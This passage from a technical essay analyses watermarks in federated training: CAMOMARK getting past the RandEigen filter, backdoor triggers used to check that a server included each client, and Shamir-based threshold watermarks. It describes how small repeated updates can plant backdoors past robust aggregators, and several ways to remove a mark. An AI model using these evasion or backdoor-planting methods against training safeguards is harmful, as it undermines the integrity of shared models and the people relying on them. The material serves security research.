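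Another difference is that all of FedIPR's clients marked the model. A robust aggregator looks for the few clients that differ from a presumed honest majority. When every client adds a mark, there is no unmarked majority to compare against. In the experiments on language models, at most 30% of the clients marked their text, so the filter could compare their updates with those of the unmarked majority. This suggests that a hospital that marks its data alone is in a much weaker position than ten hospitals that all do so, even when each uses a different key.

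### Small signals that add up

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* proposes CAMOMARK, a watermark that isn't designed to be strong in any one round. The marking client keeps its update close to what honest clients would send, while preserving a little of the watermark's effect. It can't see the other clients' updates, so it estimates them from its own unmarked data.

A signal too small to stand out in any one round can still be detectable at the end of training, because the filter checks each round separately while the model accumulates changes across all of them. If a client adds the same small signal in 300 rounds, the total is 300 times as large as the signal from one round. Random noise that differs from round to round grows only by a factor of about 17, the square root of 300.

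The tests again used 30 clients and RandEigen. Each marking client had its own key. In the first column of results below, two clients marked their text and each tested the model alone, using 3.3% of the training data. In the others, two, three or four clients pooled their keys and marked text. All the results are p-values for models fine-tuned on Alpaca for 300 rounds:

| Model | 3.3%, testing alone | 6.6%, pooled | 10%, pooled | 13.3%, pooled |
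|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.017 | 0.0008 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Qwen | 0.018 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| LLaMA | 0.0036 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The ordinary green-list mark failed in every pooled test under RandEigen. Its lowest p-value was 0.096, for Qwen with four marking clients. So the filter still worked when 13.3% of clients were marking, although its theoretical guarantee covers only up to 8.33%.

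A p-value of 0.018 is weak evidence, because about one unrelated model in 55 would score as well by chance. A hospital that checked 100 unrelated models would expect about two false alarms. The paper's threshold of 0.05 is lenient for an accusation of misuse, although its ethics section describes p-values as statistical evidence, not proof of ownership.

The figure also hides a large difference between the two clients, because the median of two p-values is their average. The paper mentions that one client with Qwen and Alpaca reached $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If that was one of these two, the other must have had a p-value of about 0.036. One client would then have good evidence and the other almost none, even though both followed the same procedure.

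The evidence is much stronger at 13.3%, where it reaches $5 \times 10^{-11}$, but this requires four of the 30 clients to cooperate and share their secrets with each other. That evidence would hold up even if someone tested a million models, though it is still a billion times weaker than the $2^{-64}$ standard. The Pythia results show that adding clients doesn't always help.

The researchers chose keys for which the model scored about 0.5 before training. A dishonest claimant could instead look for a key that already gives the public base model a low p-value. A judge should therefore run the test on the base model too.

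The mark may also have reduced the model's quality in the case with the best evidence. Qwen trained on Alpaca text answered 34.9% of test questions correctly with no mark and plain averaging, 33.2% with the ordinary mark and RandEigen, and 27.9% with CAMOMARK and RandEigen. The paper considers the effects on quality minor and attributes them to RandEigen removing too many honest updates. In the other five combinations of model and text, accuracy fell by at most one point.

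### Room for marks is room for sabotage

If a watermark can get past the best available filter, an attack might too. RandEigen limits how far unusual clients can move the average in one round, but within that limit it can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Simpler filters were known to have this problem by 2019, when Gilad Baruch and colleagues showed that small changes, repeated round after round, could plant backdoors in a federated model despite the filters of the time.

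Sabotage may not get past RandEigen as easily as CAMOMARK does. A watermark needs only a slight preference among already likely words, spread over many contexts, and the client that owns the key knows where to look for it. A saboteur who wants the model to give dangerous answers may need a larger change. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* notes that its updates aren't meant to cause errors, but it didn't test how much harm a saboteur could do within the same limits. Until someone tests this, it seems unwise to assume that a filter that lets these marks through still protects the model.

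An honest server that filters updates strictly protects the model but also erases innocent clients' watermarks, and relaxing the filter to preserve them makes sabotage easier. Clients can't tell whether a server uses RandEigen for security or to destroy the watermarks they rely on as evidence, since both look the same from outside.

Camouflaging marks is useful mainly when the clients don't trust the server. Clients that trust it could instead agree in advance on where to put their marks, as in the separate regions of RobWE, and let the server strictly filter everything else.

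Secure aggregation would stop such a server more directly. A strong aggregator has to compare individual updates, and with secure aggregation the server would see only their sum (unless it can request sums over many groups, as in FedAttr). But secure aggregation would also disable the defence against sabotage, which relies on the same comparison.

### Checking that the server included everyone

A server that can't read the updates can still leave out some clients. An outside contractor that coordinates training for several hospitals might do this to save computing time or to favour one hospital. Qin, Yang and Tang (*Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, 2026) designed the check mentioned earlier, in which a client plants a short-lived trigger and looks for it in the next global model.

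Before training, each of the $n$ clients receives a secret number from 0 to $n-1$, through a shuffling protocol or a trusted dealer. These numbers determine which client is the checker in each round, so there is always exactly one, and the server doesn't know which client it is. The checker stamps a patch of 2 by 2 pixels on some of its images, gives those images a label of its choice, and computes the update that would teach the model to associate the patch with the label. It multiplies this update by ten to make up for the averaging and adds it to its ordinary update.

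When the new global model arrives, the checker tests it on the stamped images. If the model gives at least 70% of them the chosen label, the checker concludes that the server included its update. In the experiments, the rate stayed above 70% when the server was honest and dropped to about 10%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes, when the server left out the checker's update.

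A server that omits a share $\rho$ of the clients gets caught in a given round only if the checker is among them. Over $k$ rounds, the probability that at least one check fails is

$$P = 1 - (1-\rho)^k$$

If the server leaves out 10% of the clients, the formula gives a 65% chance of detection within ten rounds, 99% within 44 and more than 99.99% within 100. The formula assumes that the checker in each round is an independent random draw. The clients actually take turns, so a server that always leaves out the same client is certain to do so in a round when that client is the checker within $n$ rounds. A server that leaves out a client only once will probably go undetected.

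For ResNet-18, the check added about one second per round, while a cryptographic method that proves the whole sum correct took 1,934 seconds. But the trigger shows only that the server included the checker's update, so the server could still have added something of its own to the sum. A dishonest checker could also report a failure that didn't happen, and the others couldn't verify the report without seeing the trigger.

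Each institution fine-tunes its own copy of the final model on clean data to remove the last traces of the triggers, which brings accuracy back to about the level of plain averaging. This fine-tuning is also a mild removal attack on any lasting watermark a client has in the model, so a project that uses both would have to test them together. Qin and colleagues tested the check only on image classifiers and didn't combine it with ownership watermarks.

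A group can't easily combine this check with robust aggregation. The checker's update is technically a backdoor attack at ten times the normal strength, so an honest server that filters its clients' updates would reject it. The checker would then report the server for cheating.

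## A watermark that only a group of clients can verify

Secure aggregation stops a server from picking out marked updates, but those updates are still averaged with the others. If every client has its own key, each mark gets weaker as more clients join. Using the same key for all clients keeps the mark strong, but then any client can check it alone and probably erase it. In *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (ICML 2026), Tameem Bakr, Anish Ambreth and Nils Lukas propose that the clients embed one mark together, with nobody holding the whole key. Each of the $K$ clients has a share of the key, and at least $t$ of them must cooperate to check a suspect model.

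### Why separate marks fade

In this kind of weight watermark, the key is a list $\tau$ of $d$ random numbers, positive and negative, with a typical size of 1. This list defines a direction in weight space. The clients push the weights slightly in that direction during training and later check whether a suspect model's weights are shifted in that direction.

Suppose each client has its own direction $\tau_k$ and adds it to its model. After averaging, the global model contains

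$$m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tau_k$$

The squared length of this combined mark is

$$\lVert m\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\Big(\sum_k \lVert\tau_k\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\ne k}\tau_j\cdot\tau_k\Big) \approx \frac{Kd}{K^2} = \frac{d}{K}$$

Each direction has a squared length of about $d$. The dot products of different random directions are negative as often as positive, so they nearly cancel. The combined mark therefore has a length of about $\sqrt{d/K}$, which is $1/\sqrt{K}$ times the length of a single client's mark.

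Bakr and colleagues explain the fading of separate marks this way, but a single client's evidence fades even faster. When client $k$ multiplies the model by its own direction, only its own part of the mark contributes, so the result is about $d/K$ instead of $d$. With 16 clients, the combined mark is a quarter of the length of one full mark, but each client reads only a sixteenth of its own mark. The background from the ordinary weights stays as large as before.

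This arithmetic applies when all clients push with a fixed strength. FedIPR's clients push only on bits that are still read incorrectly, so their marks are limited by the number of bits instead. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* includes a design goal that marks with separate keys don't weaken each other. But in its tests of CAMOMARK, at most four of the 30 clients marked their text, which is too few to show what happens when all of them do.

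### One key for everybody

He and Joshi (2025), in *PPFL-RDSN*, took the other option for a network that restores images after encryption and compression. Ten clients train it together, and all of them hold the same secret key. From the key, each client computes the same small set $J$ of weights, between 0.01% and 1% of the total, and a random-looking sign $s_j$ for each. During training it adds the penalty

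$$\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}\left(\theta_j s_j - \beta\right)^2$$

which pulls each chosen weight $\theta_j$ towards $+\beta$ or $-\beta$, depending on its sign. All clients push the same weights the same way, so averaging doesn't weaken the mark. To check a model, a client computes the average of $\theta_j s_j$ over the set. An unmarked model gives about 0 and a marked one about $\beta$, so the threshold is $\beta/2$. With at least 500 weights in the set, He and Joshi put the chance of a false match below one in a million.

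Before using the global model, the clients check this mark to confirm that nobody has replaced the model. Every client needs the key to do this, and He and Joshi assume that the clients follow the protocol. A client that wants to steal the model can compute $J$ and set those weights to zero, which should reduce accuracy only slightly because they are at most 1% of the network. That client, or a server that got the key from any client, could also write the mark into a model that the group never trained, and the check would then accept the substitute.

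The tests don't show whether the watermark survives changes to the network. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, 70% pruning or added noise, the marked network's image quality was within about 0.2 decibels of the unmarked network's, but the comparison doesn't include the mark's score.

### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks and each would carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each person one number.

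Suppose the secret is 7, and any three clients should be able to recover it, but no two. Somebody picks a random polynomial of degree two whose constant term is the secret, such as

$$q(x) = 7 + 2x + x^2$$

Client 1 receives $q(1) = 10$, client 2 receives $q(2) = 15$, and client 3 receives $q(3) = 22$. Three points determine a parabola, so the three clients can work out its value at zero:

$$3\cdot 10 - 3\cdot 15 + 22 = 7$$

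The multipliers 3, −3 and 1, called Lagrange coefficients, depend only on which clients take part, so they can be public. A fourth client would hold $q(4) = 31$. Clients 1, 2 and 4 would also get 7, using the multipliers 8/3, −2 and 1/3.

Two shares should reveal nothing about the secret, but in ordinary arithmetic they reveal a lot. If clients 1 and 2 know that the polynomial's coefficients are non-negative whole numbers, only $5 + 5x$ and $7 + 2x + x^2$ pass through their points, so the secret must be 5 or 7.

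Shamir therefore calculates modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. With the prime 37, the four shares stay the same, but now every secret from 0 to 36 fits the first two. For example, the secret could be 8 if the third share is 23, or 30 if the third share is 8. All 37 secrets are equally likely, so clients 1 and 2 together know no more about the secret than an outsider.

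For this guarantee to hold, the software has to convert the watermark key's fractional numbers to whole numbers and use a modulus large enough that the results of training and marking don't wrap around.

### Setting up the key

In the simpler version of the protocol, a trusted dealer draws the key $\tau$, splits each entry by Shamir's method, and gives client $k$ its list of shares, $s_k$. The dealer then publishes a commitment to the key and deletes the key. The clients have to trust that the dealer deletes it and that the shares are consistent with one another, though cryptographers have known since 1985 how to let recipients check the shares.

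The other version needs no dealer. Each client draws a random list $w_k$, and the key is the sum of all the lists, which nobody computes. In the toy case, three clients might draw 4, 1 and 2, so the secret is 7, although none of them knows it. Each client then hides its number in its own polynomial, sends every other client one point on it, and adds up the points it receives. The sum of the polynomials is a polynomial with the secret as its constant term, so each total is an ordinary Shamir share.

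Bakr and colleagues write that this preserves the secrecy of Shamir's scheme, but in the first version of the paper (February 2026) only the shares have that secrecy. Each client also keeps the list it drew, and because the key is the sum of these lists, each list is correlated with the key. With entries drawn from a normal distribution, as the paper specifies, the cosine similarity between one client's list and the key is about $1/\sqrt{K}$, compared with about 0 for an unrelated list.

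A client can therefore use its own list as a weaker key. One client out of four would get half of the group's detection score. If 16 of 32 clients added their lists together, they would get about 71% of it, even if the threshold were 17. When the mark is strong, a group below the threshold could check a model on its own and would know roughly what to subtract to remove the mark. Using a trusted dealer avoids this leak.

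The setup without a dealer also takes more work. With 4 to 16 clients on a simulated fast network, it took each client less than a minute. The computation per client grows with $K$ times $t$, so if the threshold stays at the same fraction of the group, each client in a group of 128 would need 64 times as much computation as in a group of 16. Data volume could be the bigger obstacle for language models. A share has as many entries as the key, so for a model with 7 billion weights and four bytes per entry, each client would have to send 28 gigabytes to every other client. Marking only part of the network would reduce this.

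### Embedding without assembling the key

To embed the mark, each client needs a piece $w_k$ such that all the pieces add up to the key. Without a dealer, the lists that the clients drew already add up to the key, so each client uses its list as its piece. With a dealer, each client gets its piece by multiplying its share by its public Lagrange coefficient. In the toy case the pieces are 30, −45 and 22, which add up to 7.

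In each round, client $k$ trains its copy of the model to get the weights $\theta_k$ and then sends

$$u_k = \theta_k + g\,w_k$$

through secure aggregation. The number $g$ sets the strength and is the same for all clients. The server adds up the $K$ contributions and divides by $K$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k + \frac{g}{K}\,\tau$$

The key appears only in this average, added to the ordinary training result. The server never sees an individual client's contribution, so it can't collect the pieces of the key.

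The pieces cancel correctly only if everyone uses the same $g$. If the three clients multiplied their pieces by 1, 1.1 and 0.9, the sum would be $30 - 49.5 + 19.8 = 0.3$ instead of something near 7. But a sensible strength depends on how much training changes the weights in that round, and this differs between clients. So Bakr and colleagues have each client propose a strength,

$$g_k = c\cdot \lVert\Delta\theta_k\rVert\cdot e_k$$

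where $\lVert\Delta\theta_k\rVert$ is the length of its update, $e_k$ is a running average that smooths out jumps between rounds, and $c$ is a setting that the whole group shares. The clients add up their proposals by secure aggregation, and everyone uses the total as $g$. The mark then enters the model at the average proposed strength, $g/K$, which doesn't shrink as the group grows.

Absent clients are a problem for the version with a dealer. If client 2 misses a round, the pieces add up to 52 instead of 7, and the error goes into the model. The clients who are present could switch to the Lagrange coefficients for their own group if there are at least $t$ of them. A phone project that picks ten of its 100 clients per round would then need a threshold of ten or less. The version without a dealer is less affected by absences. Each list resembles the key a little, so a missing list removes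 only a small part of the mark, but this resemblance also makes the version leak.

The data weights in FedAvg disrupt the cancellation, just as different strengths do. A client can avoid this by weighting its model before adding its piece.

### Checking a suspect model

To check a suspect model, a group needs the product of its weights $\theta$ and the key, and it can get this without rebuilding the key. Each client multiplies the weights by its own share, and the group combines the results with the Lagrange coefficients:

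$$\theta\cdot\tau = \sum_{i}\lambda_i\,(\theta\cdot s_i)$$

For example, suppose three clients hold the shares $(10, -2)$, $(15, 2)$ and $(22, 8)$ of the key $(7, -4)$, and the suspect model has the weights $(0.2, -0.5)$. Each client computes the dot product of its share and the weights, which gives 3, 2 and 0.4. Combining these results gives $3\cdot 3 - 3\cdot 2 + 0.4 = 3.4$. The full key gives the same value, $7\cdot 0.2 + 4\cdot 0.5$, but no client has had to show its share to anyone else.

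The group then has to decide whether the result is larger than chance would produce. It divides by the lengths of the two lists to get the cosine similarity. (The length of a long random key is always close to $\sqrt{d}$, so the group doesn't need the key for this either.) The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which this similarity exceeds the average for unmarked models:

$$z = \frac{\cos(\theta, \tau) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

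Bakr and colleagues measured $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by training five unmarked image classifiers on each of three datasets and comparing each classifier with 2,000 random directions. The similarities followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.009 to 0.010. In theory, random directions over all 11 million weights of their network, ResNet-18, should give a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so a group that applied that formula to the whole network would have set its threshold far too low.

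They accept a model as marked if $z$ is at least 4, or a similarity of about 0.04. An unrelated model would pass about once in 31,000 checks. That's reasonable for checking a few suspect models, but the $2^{-64}$ standard that Tekgul and colleagues used would require a $z$ of about 9.1.

The calculation also assumes that every client reports its number honestly. If client 1 overstates its number by 1, the total rises by 3. A client that leaked the model could spoil the check this way. A group could also make up a high score to accuse an innocent company, so an outside judge has no reason to believe a score that the accusers computed among themselves.

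The dealer's commitment helps with that only if the group eventually rebuilds the key and shows that it matches. This exposes the key, as ordinary ownership proofs do. So the secret check is mainly useful for screening suspects before a dispute, which the group can do repeatedly without exposing the key. Without a dealer, nobody knows the key, so nobody can commit to it, but each client could publish a hash of its share instead.

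Even screening can leak the key if outsiders choose the models. An outsider could submit a model in which the first weight is 1 and all the others are 0, and the group's result would be the first entry of the key. In the example above, that is $3\cdot 10 - 3\cdot 15 + 22 = 7$. A group should therefore keep its scores private and check only models it has found itself.

### From 4 clients to 128

Bakr and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from random weights for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They used between 4 and 128 clients. They kept the total number of images per training step fixed, so adding clients reduced the number of images per client but not the number of training steps. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

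For comparison, each client also embedded its own direction with the same update rule. These separate marks fell below the threshold of 4 once there were 16 or more clients. The shared mark stayed above it on all three datasets up to 128 clients, the largest number tested, although its strength was set to 0.025, compared with 0.1 for the separate marks.

The gap between the two methods is real, but the number 16 depends on the setup. A higher strength would have kept the separate marks readable for somewhat longer, and a penalty like FedIPR's might have worked even better.

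Strength costs accuracy. With 32 clients, the models classified these percentages of the test images correctly:

| Strength $c$ | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 88.08 | 61.33 | 53.98 |
| 0.025 | 87.93 | 61.31 | 53.67 |
| 0.05 | 87.62 | 60.47 | 53.51 |
| 0.075 | 87.36 | 59.55 | 53.45 |
| 0.1 | 86.89 | 58.80 | 52.59 |

At 0.025 the loss was at most 0.31 points, less than the variation between runs. At 0.1 it was 1.2 to 2.5 points.

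The first version of the paper tested only image classifiers, with a similar mix of images on every client. The May 2026 revision adds tests with unevenly distributed data and with the fine-tuning of language models. As in the first version, the main results are that the mark remains detectable with 128 clients and that the loss of accuracy is minimal.

### What removes the mark

The removal tests used 32 clients and a strength of 0.025. Storing the weights with 8 or 4 bits each had almost no effect on the score. Pruning lowered it gradually, but it stayed above 4 even after Bakr and colleagues removed 90% of the weights, or 90% of the channels in each layer. They didn't retrain the pruned models.

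Fine-tuning for 100 epochs on 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data didn't bring the score below 4 either, and it reduced accuracy considerably. These results depend on the attack as well as the watermark, since the attacker used the same learning rate as the original training. A lower learning rate would probably preserve more accuracy but would also change the weights less.

A participant can do better because it has seen the global model after every round. The mark shifts the model in the same direction each time, so the attacker can add up the changes over all of training, treat the total as an estimate of the key, and add a term to the fine-tuning loss that reduces the estimated mark. This worked better than plain fine-tuning and could push the score below 4, but by then the model had lost a lot of accuracy.

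The estimate is poor because most of the total change comes from ordinary learning. A score of 10, for example, means a cosine similarity of about 0.09, so the key's direction accounts for less than 1% of the weights' squared length. Subtracting everything that training added removes the learning along with the mark. The mark is also protected from the subtraction attack that Sakhnovych used on WAFFLE, because the server never sends out a copy that contains only the mark. But Bakr and colleagues have not proved that estimating the key is hard, and they acknowledge that better attacks may exist.

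Distillation reliably removes the mark, as expected for a weight watermark. In the tests, the attacker trained a fresh network for 100 epochs, half on the marked model's answers and half on the true labels. With less than 20% of the training data, the copy performed too poorly to be of much use. In a project with 32 equally sized clients, an attacker would need the data of seven to reach that share, but in a project with four equally sized hospitals, each one already has 25%. A single member is therefore most likely to be able to remove the watermark in the smallest groups, which may also have the least trouble agreeing on one.

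Shuffling the network's filters might work better for a thief than any of these attacks, since it doesn't reduce accuracy. Uchida and colleagues made their watermark immune to shuffling, but this one is vulnerable because its check pairs each weight with one particular entry of the key. In the toy example, swapping the two weights changes the reading from 3.4 to −4.3. A group with a threshold key would have to undo the shuffle before checking, by matching each filter in the suspect model to the most similar one in its own copy. That should be easy if the thief only shuffled the filters, and harder if the thief also fine-tuned or pruned them heavily.

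A weight check does not work if the thief offers the model only through a web service, because it needs access to the weights. Trigger sets can be tested through the service, but they are hard to split among clients in the same way. Each client can compute its part of a weight check separately because the check is a sum of products. A network's output on a trigger image is not such a sum, so somebody has to assemble the whole image and send it to the suspect service.

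### Choosing the number of clients

The threshold is the minimum number of clients needed to verify the mark, but that many clients can also rebuild the key and erase the mark. With eleven hospitals and a threshold of six, five dishonest hospitals learn nothing about the key from their shares. But if six hospitals refuse to help or have lost their shares, the other five can't verify the mark.

Requiring everybody's consent would be the safest choice against erasure and the worst against theft, because a hospital that leaked the model could veto the investigation. Suppose up to $f$ clients might be dishonest. The threshold has to be higher than $f$, so that they can't use the key, and no higher than $K - f$, so that the others can do without them:

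$$f < t \le K - f$$

This is possible only if most clients are honest. If up to five of eleven hospitals may be thieves, the threshold must be six. Shamir recommends the same proportions for protecting any key against both loss and theft.

That calculation assumes every honest client is willing to help verify the mark. Some may have left the field by the time a stolen copy appears, or may not want a dispute with a company they work with. A lower threshold allows for this but makes it easier for a few clients to erase the mark. A hospital that wants to prove its contribution without the other clients' help would still need its own mark.

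Clients needn't all have equal power. Shamir suggests giving some people several shares, so that a company's president can sign a cheque alone while three ordinary executives must sign together. A federated project could likewise give more shares to a hospital that contributed more data, as long as no single hospital gets enough to reach the threshold.

The group can also replace its shares without changing the key, which is useful because a dispute may begin years after training ends. In the toy case, the clients add a polynomial with a constant term of zero, such as $3x + 2x^2$, to the old one. The shares 10, 15 and 22 become 15, 29 and 49, and the key is still $3\cdot 15 - 3\cdot 29 + 49 = 7$. A thief who stole one share before the change and two after it can't combine them to recover the key. If a hospital closes or leaves the project, the others can refresh their shares without it. Its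 old share is then useless unless enough of the others have kept their old shares.
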